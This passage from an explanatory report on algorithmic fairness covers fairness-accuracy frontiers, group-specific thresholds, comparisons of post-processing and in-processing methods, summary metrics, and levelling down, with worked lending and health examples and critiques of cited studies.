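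The report should give the threshold's value and explain how the evaluator set it, including on which population, for what false match rate, and whether all groups share it. If the measure combines two kinds of error, the report should give the weights and show how the frontier changes under other weights. It should describe the measure more precisely than "Gini", because the same disparity can be 0.75 in one paper and 1 in another. It should also define the horizontal axis precisely, particularly if "total error" leaves out false matches.

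The most useful addition is a table of every group's error rates for every candidate. Howard and colleagues published such a table, so anyone who distrusts GARBE can plot another measure on the vertical axis and see which of the 126 algorithms remain.

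## Tracing and comparing the frontiers of trainable models

A finished face matcher with a fixed threshold is one point on the plot. A developer who trains a model can get many points from it, because each choice of thresholds turns the same scores into different decisions, with their own total error and gap. The best of these points form the model's frontier, so comparing two models means comparing two curves.

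### One model, many thresholds

Suppose a lender scores 200 loan applicants, 100 in each of two groups. The scores are calibrated, so 80% of the people scored 0.8 would repay. Group A has 60 people at 0.8 and 40 at 0.3. Group B has 30 at 0.8, 20 at 0.45 and 50 at 0.3. The lender measures the gap as the difference between the groups' selection rates (the share of each group it approves), so a gap of zero is demographic parity.

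Approving a person with score s produces 1 − s errors on average, and rejecting that person produces s, so approval produces fewer expected errors whenever s is above 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the lender approves 60 people in A and 30 in B. It can expect 18 errors among the 90 people it approves and 36 among the 110 it rejects, for a total error rate of 27% (54 in 200). The gap in approval rates is 30 points.

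To narrow the gap, the lender can approve more people in B or fewer in A. Each changed decision narrows the gap by one point, so the lender should start with the changes that add the fewest errors. Approving someone with a score s below 0.5 adds 1 − 2s errors, which is 0.1 at a score of 0.45 and 0.4 at 0.3. Rejecting someone in A with a score of 0.8 adds 0.6. The lender therefore adds the fewest errors by approving B's 20 people at 0.45 and then 10 of its 50 people at 0.3.

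| Approved in A | Approved in B | Expected errors | Total error | Gap, in points | Added error per point of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 54 | 27% | 30 | – |
| 60 | 50 | 56 | 28% | 10 | 0.05 points |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 30% | 0 | 0.2 points |

Each of the last ten points of parity adds four times as much error as each of the first twenty, because the lender has already used up the borderline cases.

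The 50 people in B who score 0.3 are tied, so the lender has to pick 10 of them by lot. A lottery also gives the points on the frontier between the rows. For example, approving a random half of the 20 people at 0.45 gives an error of 27.5% and a gap of 20 points. The frontier here is two straight segments, the second steeper than the first. With finely graded scores, ties are rare and the frontier is a smooth curve.

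The lender could reach the middle row with a common threshold of 0.45, since nobody in A scores between 0.3 and 0.8. But to close the gap completely, a common threshold would have to drop to 0.3, which approves everyone and raises total error to 46%. Separate thresholds close the gap with a total error of 30%.

### Why group-specific thresholds are optimal

In *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) proved that no rule can do better than this kind of thresholding for a broad class of disparity measures, which they call linear. A linear measure is a weighted sum of the decisions, with weights that don't depend on the decisions. Differences between two groups in selection rates, true positive rates or false positive rates are all linear. The ratio and the Gini coefficient are not, because each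 divides by a quantity that changes with the decisions.

The proof adapts the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result about designing the most powerful statistical test for a given rate of false alarms. The best rule says yes to a person when

probability of a true yes > 1/2 + (t/2) × w

where w is the weight of that person's decision in the gap and t is a number that the developer adjusts until the gap is small enough. For demographic parity, with A as the group that has the higher selection rate, this gives

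threshold for A = 1/2 + t / (2p_A)

threshold for B = 1/2 − t / (2p_B)

where p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of the population. (One of the paper's corollaries omits the 2 in the denominator, but the general theorem implies it.)

The number t is the rate at which total error rises as the gap closes. For the lender, each group is half the population, so the thresholds are 0.5 + t for A and 0.5 − t for B. B's threshold falls to 0.45 when t is 0.05 and to 0.3 when t is 0.2, the two rates in the table. A's threshold rises to 0.7 when t is 0.2, but this doesn't change any decisions in A. If B were a tenth of the population, its threshold would move nine times as far as A's, because one more approval changes a smaller group's selection rate more.

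A stricter limit on the gap never lowers t, so each further unit of reduction in the gap adds at least as much error as the one before. The trade-off curve is therefore convex, which Zeng and colleagues proved for every linear disparity measure. Someone who has measured only a few points on the true frontier can estimate the rest by joining them with straight lines. The frontier between two measured points lies on or below the line joining them, so the estimate never understates the error at a given gap.

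The disparity measure also affects who is made worse off. Suppose the lender wants equal opportunity, meaning that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups. At a threshold of 0.5, it approves 48 of the 60 people in A who would repay (80%) and 24 of the 48 in B (50%). The first step is again to approve B's 20 people at 0.45, which cuts the gap to 11 points. After that, approving someone in B at 0.3 adds 0.4 errors and closes only about 0.6 of a point, while rejecting someone in A at 0.8 adds 0.6 errors and closes 1.3 points. The optimal rule therefore closes the remaining gap by rejecting about 8 of A's 60 strongest applicants at random, which is levelling down because nobody in B gains from it. Total error is then 30.5%.

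Equalized odds is harder because it requires groups to have equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates. Each threshold gives a group one pair of these rates, and plotting the pairs for all thresholds traces the group's ROC curve. Randomizing between thresholds reaches the points below the curve. For exact equality, all groups must share one point on or below every group's curve, so the group with the least informative scores limits the others. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) shows how to find the best rule when groups may differ by up to r on each rate. This is a linear program, a standard optimization problem that a computer solves in seconds. In one of the paper's examples, exact equality required random decisions, but allowing a difference of 5 percentage points did not.

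### When the optimal rule prefers lower scores

In all these examples, the best rule accepts people above a threshold. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, replaced total error with the benefit to the decision maker, and the gap in rates with the gap in average benefit to the people affected. They found that every rule on the resulting frontier still has a threshold for each group, but it can be an upper threshold, meaning that the rule accepts the people below it.

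This can happen when a yes helps some people and harms others, but not with selection rates, because they count every yes the same regardless of who receives it. In one of Wilms and Heitz's examples, a yes is worth +1 to a person whose true outcome is yes and −1 to anyone else. They compare this to a treatment that saves sick patients but has severe side effects for healthy ones. The decision maker, say a hospital, gains 1 from treating a sick patient and loses 0.5 from treating a healthy one, so without a fairness goal it would treat everyone whose probability of being sick is above one third.

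Suppose one group benefits more than the other and the hospital wants to reduce that group's advantage with the smallest loss to itself. The hospital loses 0.5 by treating a healthy person in the group, which lowers the group's total benefit by 1. It loses 1 by refusing someone who is certainly sick, which also lowers the benefit by 1. Refusing someone with a 60% chance of being sick loses it 0.4 but lowers the benefit by only 0.2, a loss of 2 per unit. The plan with the smallest loss is therefore to treat everybody in the group, including people it will probably harm, and then to start refusing the patients most likely to be sick. In Wilms and Heitz's synthetic population, rules with an upper threshold for one group made up the whole frontier wherever the gap in average benefit was below 0.18.

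Few hospitals would defend such a rule, yet no other rule has both lower error and lower disparity. A developer who looks only at the plot won't see the problem, particularly if the rule is hidden inside a trained model. The theorem covers one fairness score at a time, so it doesn't extend to equalized odds.

### Estimating the best achievable frontier

The theory assumes that each person's true probability of a positive outcome is known. A developer has only a model's estimates, so a poor frontier may reflect a poor model. Estimating the best achievable frontier would show how much the developer's frontier could improve.

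Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, proposed a way to make this estimate. A soft label is a probability, such as 0.8, in place of a plain yes or no. Their method needs only a soft label and a group for each person. It doesn't use income, education or any other input, and it doesn't train a model. The steps are:

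1. Split the soft labels at random into two sets.
2. Choose a value of t, and use the first set to estimate the groups' shares and, from them, the thresholds.
3. Apply these thresholds to the second set and calculate the total error and the gap.
4. Adjust t by bisection, which means repeatedly halving the range in which the right value must lie, and repeat until the gap is close to the target.

Each value of t gives a point on the estimated frontier. If c is a person's soft label, the estimated error is the average of c over everyone plus a second term, which is the sum of 1 − 2c over the people selected divided by the total number of people. For the lender's 200 applicants at a threshold of 0.5, this is 0.54 − 0.27 = 0.27, the same 27% as before. The method covers demographic parity and equal opportunity for two groups.

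Sharma and colleagues tested it on synthetic data, on images labelled by many people (the soft label is the share who chose each answer) and on Adult, a US census dataset often used to predict who earns more than $50,000. For Adult, they took the soft labels from a logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Across five runs, the estimated frontier lay below the curves of three competing methods and varied less than they did. A fourth method, MIFPO, often gave even lower error for demographic parity, but Sharma and colleagues say it optimizes a different, looser bound that may be unattainable.

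The estimated frontier can lie below the competing methods and still be wrong. Overconfident soft labels, with too many values close to 0 or 1, make the best achievable error look smaller than it is, so the estimated frontier would lie below every real method. Calibrated but uninformative labels make that error look larger, so a better model could beat the supposed limit. The curve on Adult is therefore at best the limit for the logistic regression's scores. The paper's guarantees also assume clean soft labels and a value of t fixed in advance, whereas the bisection sets t from the data.

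In *Rethinking Pareto Frontier* (ICLR 2026), Chai, Lu and Wang asked a narrower question about the best frontier for one type of network, such as the image classifier ResNet-50. Earlier estimates were made by randomly flipping some of a trained network's decisions in each group. Chai and colleagues proved that, when the ROC curves have the usual rounded shape, adjusting thresholds as well gives higher accuracy with the same gap between groups. The earlier estimates were therefore too pessimistic, and some real methods did better than the supposed frontiers.

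Their replacement ignores the network's parameters and works with four numbers, the true positive rate and true negative rate in each group. Total accuracy is a weighted sum of these rates, and the gaps for demographic parity and equalized odds are also simple functions of them. This replaces an intractable training problem with a small convex problem of finding the four rates that give the highest accuracy while keeping the gap below a limit. To keep the answer realistic, Chai and colleagues capped total accuracy and accuracy within each group at what ordinary training achieves.

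These caps can be very loose, as the lender's example shows. Ordinary decisions are 76% accurate in A and 70% accurate in B. Both figures are arithmetically compatible with equal selection rates of 60%, for instance with a true positive rate of 81% and a true negative rate of 60% in B. Under this method, the lender would therefore appear able to reach parity with no increase in error, at 27%, when the real minimum with these scores is 30%. Chai and colleagues describe their frontier as an upper bound on accuracy, so a model that falls short of it may already be as good as possible.

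The same paper proves that when base rates differ, a system whose decisions meet both demographic parity and equalized odds can do no better than giving everyone the same answer, which for the lender means a total error of 46%. Smola and Smola showed the same result for scores.

### Retraining with a penalty or a constraint

The main alternative to adjusting thresholds after training is in-processing, which changes the training itself. The developer can add a penalty and minimize prediction loss + λ × disparity, where a larger λ puts more weight on reducing the disparity. The developer can also set a constraint and minimize the loss while keeping the disparity below a limit. The disparity usually jumps as individual decisions flip, so training often uses a smoother substitute, and the finished model may miss its target. Each λ or limit produces one model, so tracing a frontier of 20 points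 requires training 20 models. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, point out that this is hardly practical for a large model whose operator must respond to new rules after release. A method called YOTO avoids the repeated training by using a single network that takes the trade-off setting as an input, but the network may need to be about twice as wide to match separately trained ones.

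### Cruz and Hardt's comparison of 11,000 models

Is the extra training worth it? After Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed group-specific thresholds for equalized odds in 2016, researchers published hundreds of papers claiming to improve on them. Many developers came to see thresholds as a crude baseline. Cruz and Hardt argued that two mistakes had distorted the comparisons. (Hardt is an author of both papers, so he was defending his own method, but the code and the results for every model are public.)

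One mistake was to compare methods at different levels of fairness. Researchers usually applied post-processing to reach exactly equal error rates, while the newer methods left some gap and so kept more accuracy. The linear program fixes this by letting post-processing stop at any chosen gap. The other mistake was to start from different models. A new method that uses a better underlying model than the baseline will look better even if its treatment of fairness adds nothing.

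To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt introduced "unprocessing", which keeps a fairness-trained model's scores but resets each group's threshold to minimize total error, ignoring the gap. This shows how accurate the model would have been without its fairness constraint. Suppose an ordinary model has an error of 18% and a gap of 30 points, and a fairness-trained model has 20% and 10 points, so neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing lowers the second model's error only to 19%, the ordinary model has the better scores, and setting its thresholds for a gap of 10 points should match or beat the fairness-trained model. Unprocessing barely changes ordinary models, because ordinary training tends to produce calibrated scores in each group, and the most accurate threshold is then the same for every group.

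The experiment used five prediction tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey: income, commuting time, public health insurance, moving house and employment. These datasets have 0.6 to 2.3 million rows. Cruz and Hardt ran each task with four racial groups and again with the two largest. They added a medical survey of about 49,000 people, which made 11 scenarios.

In each scenario they trained 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 algorithms, with randomly chosen settings. The algorithms combined four ordinary types of model (gradient-boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression) with five fairness methods or none. Two of the fairness methods altered the data before training and three altered the training. For each scenario, Cruz and Hardt then:

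1. unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the one with the highest accuracy on validation data, ignoring fairness;
2. set group-specific thresholds on that model's scores for every permitted gap, in steps of 0.01;
3. compared the resulting curve with all 1,000 original models on test data that they had not used before.

In all 11 scenarios, the curve from this single model matched or beat every other model at every level of the gap, within 95% confidence intervals. Among the fairness methods, those that changed the training did best, while those that changed the data lost a lot of accuracy. One of the best, exponentiated gradient, took ten to a hundred times as long to train as an ordinary model. The whole experiment used about 20,500 hours of processor time.

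The most accurate model was always built on gradient-boosted trees. With four groups, it came from a fairness method in three of the five census tasks. Cruz and Hardt infer that these methods helped by producing better scores, perhaps because they used more computing power, rather than by striking a better balance between error and gap. A developer can therefore reasonably include fairness methods among the models to train. The advice is then to choose a model by accuracy alone and address the gap afterwards.

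There is a theoretical reason to expect this result. Hardt, Price and Srebro showed that if a model's scores are close to the best possible, thresholds on those scores are close to the best possible fair rule. Gradient-boosted trees are very good at tabular data (rows and columns of facts such as age and occupation), so their scores are probably close to the best possible. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text. They acknowledge that other researchers constructed cases in which post-processing does badly, though none appeared among the 11,000 models.

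"Matched" also needs some caution because the confidence intervals on the medical survey were wide and could have hidden a modest advantage for some other method. Some of the two-group tests were also easy. In two of the census tasks, the most accurate model already had a gap below 0.01, so there was almost nothing for any method to fix. The four-group tests are stronger evidence because they left more room for improvement. On the income task, the most accurate model had a gap of 0.38 with four groups, compared with 0.16 with two.

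### What later work adds

For tabular data, Cruz and Hardt's measurements are evidence against the older view that in-processing typically gives the best trade-off. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still presents that view, with the plausible argument that in-processing optimizes accuracy and fairness together.

Newer results on tabular data mostly agree with them. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) combined the two approaches by training a model under a fairness constraint until its gap fell below a set level, then post-processing it. The combination often gave no further improvement on datasets of US incomes and of ENEM, Brazil's national school exam.

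Wilms and Heitz suggest why the methods converge. They compared thresholds on a logistic regression with PF-SMG, an algorithm that searches for a whole frontier during training. On the Adult data, the frontier from 10,000 pairs of thresholds clearly dominated the one from PF-SMG. PF-SMG was not given each person's group, but its decisions differed by group as if it were approximating the optimal thresholds, because other features partly reveal the group. Wilms and Heitz expect any algorithm that searches for the frontier to end up approximating group-specific thresholds, though they present this case as an anecdote. If they are right, a developer who avoids explicit thresholds because the law may forbid them could end up with a model that applies them implicitly.

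Outside tabular data, the case for simple post-processing is weaker. A large neural network can fit its training examples almost perfectly, so its error rates on those examples are a poor guide to the gaps between groups on new ones. For this reason, *OxonFair* (2024), which describes a software toolkit, recommends enforcing fairness on separate validation data, and it reports that this approach has shown particular promise in computer vision. The recommendation concerns which data to use, so it applies to thresholds as much as to any other method.

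Two papers from 2026 report improvements over post-processing. Chai and colleagues retrain only the last layer of a trained network, with a separate adjustment for each group. They proved that this beats existing post-processing methods and reported better trade-offs on four benchmark datasets. Sakata and Fukuchi train the network's internal features so that thresholds applied later will work well. Their analysis suggests that post-processing is most efficient when these features lie close to the decision boundary of the fairest classifier, so they penalize features far from it. After training once, the developer can choose any gap. Sakata and Fukuchi report that their method consistently beat the post-processing baseline and rivalled in-processing.

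These results don't necessarily contradict Cruz and Hardt, because both methods still make their final adjustments late, on top of improved features or scores. Cruz and Hardt would ask whether the gain remains when the baseline starts from the most accurate model available, including the new method's own scores after unprocessing. If the gain disappears, the new method has produced a better predictor, which is still useful but a different achievement.

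### Reducing a frontier to one number

When one frontier lies entirely below another, the comparison is easy. When they cross, each model is better over part of the range, and researchers often choose between them using a summary score, of which three are common.

**Distance to the ideal point** measures how far a candidate lies from an imaginary system with the best possible value on both axes. Its main attraction, described in *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023), is that a candidate that dominates another always has the shorter distance. But the result depends on the scale of the axes. The imaginary candidates C1, C2, C3 and C5 have total errors of 6.5%, 7.5%, 9.3% and 30% and gaps of 15, 5, 3 and 0 points. Measured in percentage points from zero error and zero gap, C2 is closest, at 9.0, and C3 is next, at 9.8.

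Evaluators often rescale each axis so that the best value among the candidates becomes 0 and the worst becomes 1. C3 then wins, with a distance of 0.23 against 0.34 for C2, because C5's high error stretches the error axis so much that the difference between 7.5% and 9.3% almost disappears. Without C5, rescaling puts C2 ahead again, at 0.39 against 1, so a candidate that nobody would choose can change how two others rank.

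**Hypervolume** is the area (or, with more than two axes, the volume) between a frontier and a reference point representing a bad result. A larger value is better, and unlike distance, hypervolume accounts for the whole frontier. However, the choice of reference point can change which method ranks higher. If C2 and C3 came from two different methods, a reference point of 30% error and a 15-point gap would give C2 an area of 22.5 × 10 = 225 and C3 an area of 20.7 × 12 = 248. Moving the reference point to 10% error, with the gap still at 15 points, reverses the order, with 25 for C2 and 8.4 for C3. Small differences in error matter less when the reference point is farther away.

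**Area under the trade-off curve** is a closely related measure. Han and colleagues plot accuracy against fairness, so that higher is better on both axes, and measure the area under the best points each method reaches. This avoids choosing one setting per method, but it averages over settings that no operator would use. A method can score well because of good results at 50% accuracy, even if every serious user needs at least 75%. Han and colleagues also offer a partial area, which counts only the region with acceptable accuracy or fairness. The score then depends on where the evaluator draws the limit, but the limit is explicit and relates to the use.

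None of these scores shows whether a frontier has usable points where the operator needs them. Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework...* that earlier work on the area under the curve neglected this. They plot several indicators on one radar chart, including how much of each axis the points span and how evenly they are spaced. A tunable model with many evenly spaced points gives its operator more choice than a finished product with only one point.

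Özbulak and colleagues acknowledge that evenly spaced points can still be far from the best frontier. Their formula for evenness also seems to be reversed. As printed, it gives perfectly even spacing the highest value, but they then subtract the result from 1 on the assumption that lower values are better. Anyone who reuses the indicator should test it on a simple example first.

### How model selection changes the ranking

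Each fairness method has a setting that trades accuracy for fairness. In many papers, the researchers choose one value per method and compare only the resulting points. Han and colleagues showed how much the comparison depends on that choice. They used a dataset of short biographies to predict each person's profession from 28 options, and measured gaps in true positive rates among four groups defined by gender and economic status.

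Han and colleagues compared four methods. INLP takes the text's numerical representation and repeatedly removes the directions that reveal a person's group. The other three, ADV, DADV and A-ADV, are versions of adversarial training, in which a second network learns to predict the group from the model's internal features and the model learns to prevent it. For each method, they used several rules to choose settings on development data, then measured each one's distance on test data from the ideal point of perfect accuracy and perfect fairness.

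| Rule for choosing the setting | INLP | ADV | DADV | A-ADV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 41.9 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | 39.9 | 62.1 |
| Highest fairness, losing at most 10 points of accuracy | 41.9 | 41.2 | 41.9 | 42.8 |
| Shortest distance to the ideal point | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | 36.9 |

Each of the four methods ranks first under one of the four rules. A-ADV is best under the last rule and worst under the first and third. A researcher could therefore promote any of the methods by choosing a respectable rule that ranks it first. Papers may also use different rules without intending to favor a method, so a table that copies each method's published result may reflect differences in selection rules as much as differences between methods.

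DADV ranks first by area under the curve, which needs no selection, with 44.5, followed by A-ADV with 44.0, ADV with 43.6 and INLP with 39.8. Han and colleagues conclude that DADV is slightly better overall on this dataset. However, the DADV and A-ADV curves cross, and A-ADV is better over much of the range, so DADV's half-point lead in area is a poor reason for a particular user to prefer it.

Researchers can avoid most of this by fixing the selection rule before they look at the test results, applying it to every method and publishing the full curves. A developer choosing a model for a known use may not need a summary score. If the use allows a gap of at most 5 points, for example, the developer can set each model's thresholds to meet that limit on validation data, then compare the models' total errors on fresh data.

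## Checking whether a smaller gap leaves anyone better off

Of the five imaginary candidates, C2 and C3 are both on the frontier. C3 has the smaller gap only because it makes 18 more errors in group A, and it makes no fewer errors in group B.

Moving from C1 to C2 also raises total error and narrows the gap, but it spares 8 people in B an error. A plot of error against disparity shows both moves as a step down and to the right. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs a second plot, with group A's error on the horizontal axis and group B's on the vertical. C1 is at (5, 20), C2 at (7, 12) and C3 at (9, 12). The step from C1 to C2 goes down as well as right because B's error falls. The step from C2 to C3 is levelling down, and it goes straight to the right because A's error rises while B's stays the same.

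If the operator of C2 reversed a random 2.3% of its decisions about people in A, that group's error would rise from 7% to 9%, and the system would have C3's error rates. Anyone who prefers C3 to C2 for its smaller gap is therefore choosing the same result that deliberate random mistakes would produce. Reversing 5.8% would raise A's error to 12% and close the gap completely, with a total error of 12%. C5 also closes the gap, but with a total error of 30%.

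### One group's error on each axis

In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021) worked out what shapes this second plot can take. They start from the feasible set, which contains every pair of group errors that some algorithm can achieve with its inputs (the information about each person). This set is convex because algorithms may randomize, which makes every point on the line between two feasible points feasible too.

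The 45-degree line through the origin marks equal errors. Group B has the higher error above it, and group A does below it. The other reference points are the feasible points with the lowest error for A, the lowest error for B, and the smallest gap, which is the fairest point. The Pareto frontier between the groups is the lower edge of the feasible set, from A's best point to B's best point, where one group's error can fall only if the other's rises.

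Liang and colleagues then add the gap as a third criterion. One outcome dominates another if neither group has a higher error and the gap is no larger, with at least one of the three strictly better. The outcomes that are not dominated include the favorites of someone who minimizes total error, someone who minimizes the worst group's error, and someone who puts the gap first. C3 is not dominated by C2 because its gap is smaller, although C2 is at least as good for both groups.

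Whether such outcomes remain possible depends on the inputs. Inputs are **group-skewed** if one group has the lower error at its own best point and an error no higher than the other group's at the other group's best point. Both best points then lie on the same side of the 45-degree line. Otherwise the inputs are **group-balanced**. In the usual balanced case, each group has the lower error at its own best point, so the two points lie on opposite sides of the line. The five candidates look skewed toward A, because even at C2, B's best point, B's error is 12% and A's is 7%.

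### Why only skewed inputs make both errors rise

Suppose the evaluator continues past B's best point along the edge of the feasible set, away from A's best point. Both errors rise, and at first A's rises faster. With balanced inputs, A already has the higher error here, so the gap widens and there is no reason to continue. With inputs skewed toward A, B still has the higher error, so the gap narrows. In that case, the frontier extends past B's best point to the fairest point, and along that stretch both groups lose accuracy as the gap narrows.

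*Algorithm Design* (2026), the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, states that greater fairness justifies lower accuracy for both groups if and only if the inputs are group-skewed. "Justifies" here means only that someone who puts enough weight on the gap would choose the outcome, and Liang and colleagues take no position on whether anyone should. Someone who wants to minimize total error plus *w* times the gap would prefer C3 to C2 only if *w* is above 0.9, because moving from C2 to C3 adds 1.8 points of error and removes 2 points of gap.

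Liang and colleagues show that measuring the gap as a ratio makes the frontier longer. A ratio shrinks when both groups' errors rise by the same amount, so the longer frontier includes more outcomes in which the gap narrows but neither group is better off.

Skew arises when the same information predicts the outcome better for one group. Hospitals may record data more accurately for rich patients than for poor ones, and SAT scores predict later college grades better for high-income students. Balance arises, for example, when the inputs predict equally well in both groups but mean different things, so the best rule differs between the groups. An evaluator who finds skew can therefore try collecting information that predicts better for the badly served group before accepting higher errors for everyone.

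Liang and colleagues looked for skew in two health datasets. One covers 48,784 patients of an academic hospital, and the task was to predict which of them would have more than six active chronic illnesses the following year. They trained random forests separately on each group's patients and tested each model on both groups.

| Model trained on | Error for Black patients | Error for White patients |
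|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 4.2% | 1.9% |
| White patients | 4.9% | 1.8% |

Black patients have more than twice the error rate of White patients even under the model built for Black patients, so the inputs are skewed toward White patients. When Liang and colleagues allowed only linear rules (a weighted sum of the inputs compared with a threshold), the two groups' best points almost coincided. Narrowing the gap then meant raising both groups' errors along nearly the whole frontier. The frontier's fairest point had a higher total error than giving every patient the same answer without looking at any data.

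The other dataset has 101,766 records of patients with diabetes, and the task was to predict who would return to hospital. Error rates for women and men were all between 39.3% and 39.4%, whichever group the model was trained on. There was almost no trade-off between the two groups' errors, but the models performed poorly, getting about two patients in five wrong. Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, have since developed formal tests of whether an algorithm lies on this frontier.

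### When withholding group identity does harm

A model that knows each person's group can apply each group's best rule, so both groups get their lowest feasible error at once. Liang and colleagues prove that, if the developer may use any rule, the rest of the frontier is a straight line along which the worse-off group's error stays at its minimum and the better-off group's error rises, so every further reduction of the gap is levelling down. This applies when the gap is in the same error that measures accuracy. Closing a gap in approval rates or false positive rates can still help somebody.

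A model without group identity has to use one rule for everyone. With strictly balanced inputs (each group has the lower error at its own best point), any single rule leaves at least one group above its minimum error. Liang and colleagues show that withholding identity is then worse for everyone who cares about accuracy and the gap, however they weigh the two. With skewed inputs, withholding identity doesn't hurt everyone. At B's best point, B already has its lowest possible error and is still the worse-off group, so someone who favors that point gains nothing from adding identity.

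These results concern a regulator who can ban, blur or add noise to the inputs, while a company chooses the most accurate algorithm. Liang and colleagues give an example in which half of each group has a true outcome of yes and the only available input is a test. The test is always right for group A and right 60% of the time for group B. If the company may use it, the errors are 0% for A and 40% for B. If the regulator bans it, the company can only guess, and both errors are 50%. Between these two options, a regulator who puts closing the gap first would choose the ban. But a regulator who can use group identity could add noise to A's results alone, giving both groups an error of 40%. That is still levelling down compared with free use of the test, but it is better for both groups than the ban.

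The law limits this option. US lenders, for instance, may not base decisions explicitly on race or gender. Some doctors also recommend removing race from clinical algorithms, even though they acknowledge that including it improves predictions for both groups. Such a recommendation may reflect a strong preference for equality if the inputs are skewed, but if they are balanced, no weight on a smaller error gap can justify raising both groups' errors.

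In the two health datasets, using a separate linear rule for each group brought only modest gains. People who care about both total error and the gap between groups benefited most, while those who care about only one of the two got almost no benefit.

### Minimax Pareto fairness

A developer can minimize the error of the worst-off group instead of the gap. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, add a condition they call "no unnecessary harm", which rules out C3. The model must be on the Pareto frontier between groups, meaning that no other model of the same type is at least as good for every group and better for one. From the models that meet this condition, they choose the one with the lowest worst-group error, which is C2 among the five candidates.

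In this training method, the developer trains a model to minimize a weighted sum of the groups' errors, gives more weight to any group whose error is at least as high as the lowest worst-group error reached so far, and trains again, repeating the process. The finished model doesn't need data on group membership to make predictions.

Martinez and colleagues also prove a general version of the coin-toss argument. If a model has equal error rates in all groups, every group's error rate is at least as high as it would be under the minimax model with errors deliberately added to the better-off groups until the rates are equal. A developer who must equalize error rates exactly should therefore find the minimax model first and then add errors for the better-off groups, which also shows how much error equality adds for those groups.

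One experiment used clinical notes to predict deaths in intensive care. It divided patients into eight groups by age (adult or senior), ethnicity (white or nonwhite) and outcome (survived or died).

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Largest gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.5% | 19.0% | 80.5 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 79.4% | 66.8% | 22.6 |
| Minimax Pareto | 76.2% | 72.6% | 17.1 |
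| Minimax Pareto, then equalized | 72.4% | 72.0% | 11.4 |

The worst group's accuracy rose by 54 points, but drawing equal numbers from each group during training was enough to raise it by 48. Total error more than doubled, from 10.5% to 23.8%. "No unnecessary harm" rules out only harm that helps no group, so some groups may still lose a lot for a small gain elsewhere. The groups are also defined partly by the outcome, so much of the change is a shift from one kind of error to another. A model that identifies more of the patients who will die also wrongly predicts death for more of the patients who will live.

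The last row is a measured case of levelling down. Martinez and colleagues used Hardt, Price and Srebro's post-processing method to push the groups toward equal accuracy. The gap shrank by about 6 points, but average accuracy fell by about 4 points and the worst group's accuracy did not improve.

On the Adult census data, the method made little difference. With logistic regression, accuracy for men, the group with the lower accuracy, rose from 80.5% to 81.0%, and accuracy for women fell from 92.3% to 91.9%. Both changes are about as large as the variation between test splits.

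### Pareto-efficient fairness

Minimax compares the groups with one another. Balashankar, Lees and colleagues (2019), in *What is Fair?*, compare each group with the best that a model could do for it. For a group with accuracy *f* and best achievable accuracy *f*\*, the shortfall is

ε = 1 − *f* / *f*\*

Among the models on the Pareto frontier between groups, Pareto-efficient fairness picks the one whose shortfalls vary least. In practice, the developer trains a separate model on each group to estimate *f*\*, then a joint model with a penalty on the size and variance of the shortfalls. If the joint model beats an estimate, the developer raises that estimate and trains again.

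In one synthetic example, the best classifier with equal accuracy was right 60% of the time in both groups. The method chose one that was right 71% of the time in one group and 63% in the other. The gap grew from 0 to 8 points, and both groups were better off.

The results on the Adult data show the same pattern with four groups defined by race and gender.

| Training | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Best minus worst, in points |
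|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 88.3% | 81.8% | 78.4% | 10.6 |
| Penalty for unequal accuracy | 85.3% | 85.6% | 80.6% | 77.8% | 7.8 |
| Pareto-efficient fairness | 93.5% | 91.5% | 84.4% | 79.7% | 13.8 |

Compared with ordinary training, the penalty for unequal accuracy narrowed the gap by making all four groups worse off. Pareto-efficient fairness widened the gap and made all four better off, though the best-served group gained most. An evaluator who ranked the three methods only by the gap would put the worst one for every group first and the best one last.

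It is doubtful that the method itself produced the improvement. These figures come from the largest of three networks that Balashankar and colleagues tried. In both smaller networks, ordinary training was more accurate than their method for all four groups. With ordinary training, the smallest network reached 92.9%, 91.4%, 84.9% and 80.9%, which is better for the two worst-served groups than any result from the new method. Cruz and Hardt identified this problem, in which a fairness method looks good because the baseline is a poor model. Balashankar and colleagues also report an overall accuracy of 67.8% for their method, which is impossible if every group's accuracy is at least 79.7%.

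*Predicting Angiographic Disease Status* (Balashankar, Lees and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by three of the same researchers and a new colleague, compared Pareto-efficient fairness with minimax Pareto fairness on records of 920 heart patients. It reports an accuracy of 93.9% for Pareto-efficient fairness, 87.9% for ordinary training and 83.9% for minimax. The 2019 paper gave the first two figures the other way round, though the figures for the two other methods in both tables are the same. The two numbers appear to have been swapped in one of the papers, so the heart data can't show whether Pareto-efficient fairness is more accurate than ordinary training. It is more accurate than minimax either way, but the smallest group has only 45 patients, or four or five in each test split.

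The definition has a weakness that better experiments wouldn't remove. If doctors have recorded little that predicts illness in one group, the best achievable accuracy for that group is low, and a model that reaches it has no shortfall. Balashankar and colleagues cite a study of over 4,000 emergency patients in which no symptom predicted a heart attack in white women. A model that did little better than guessing for these women could still count as perfectly fair to them. Balashankar and colleagues ask whether anyone should build a classifier in such a case.

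### Is equality worth having if it helps nobody?

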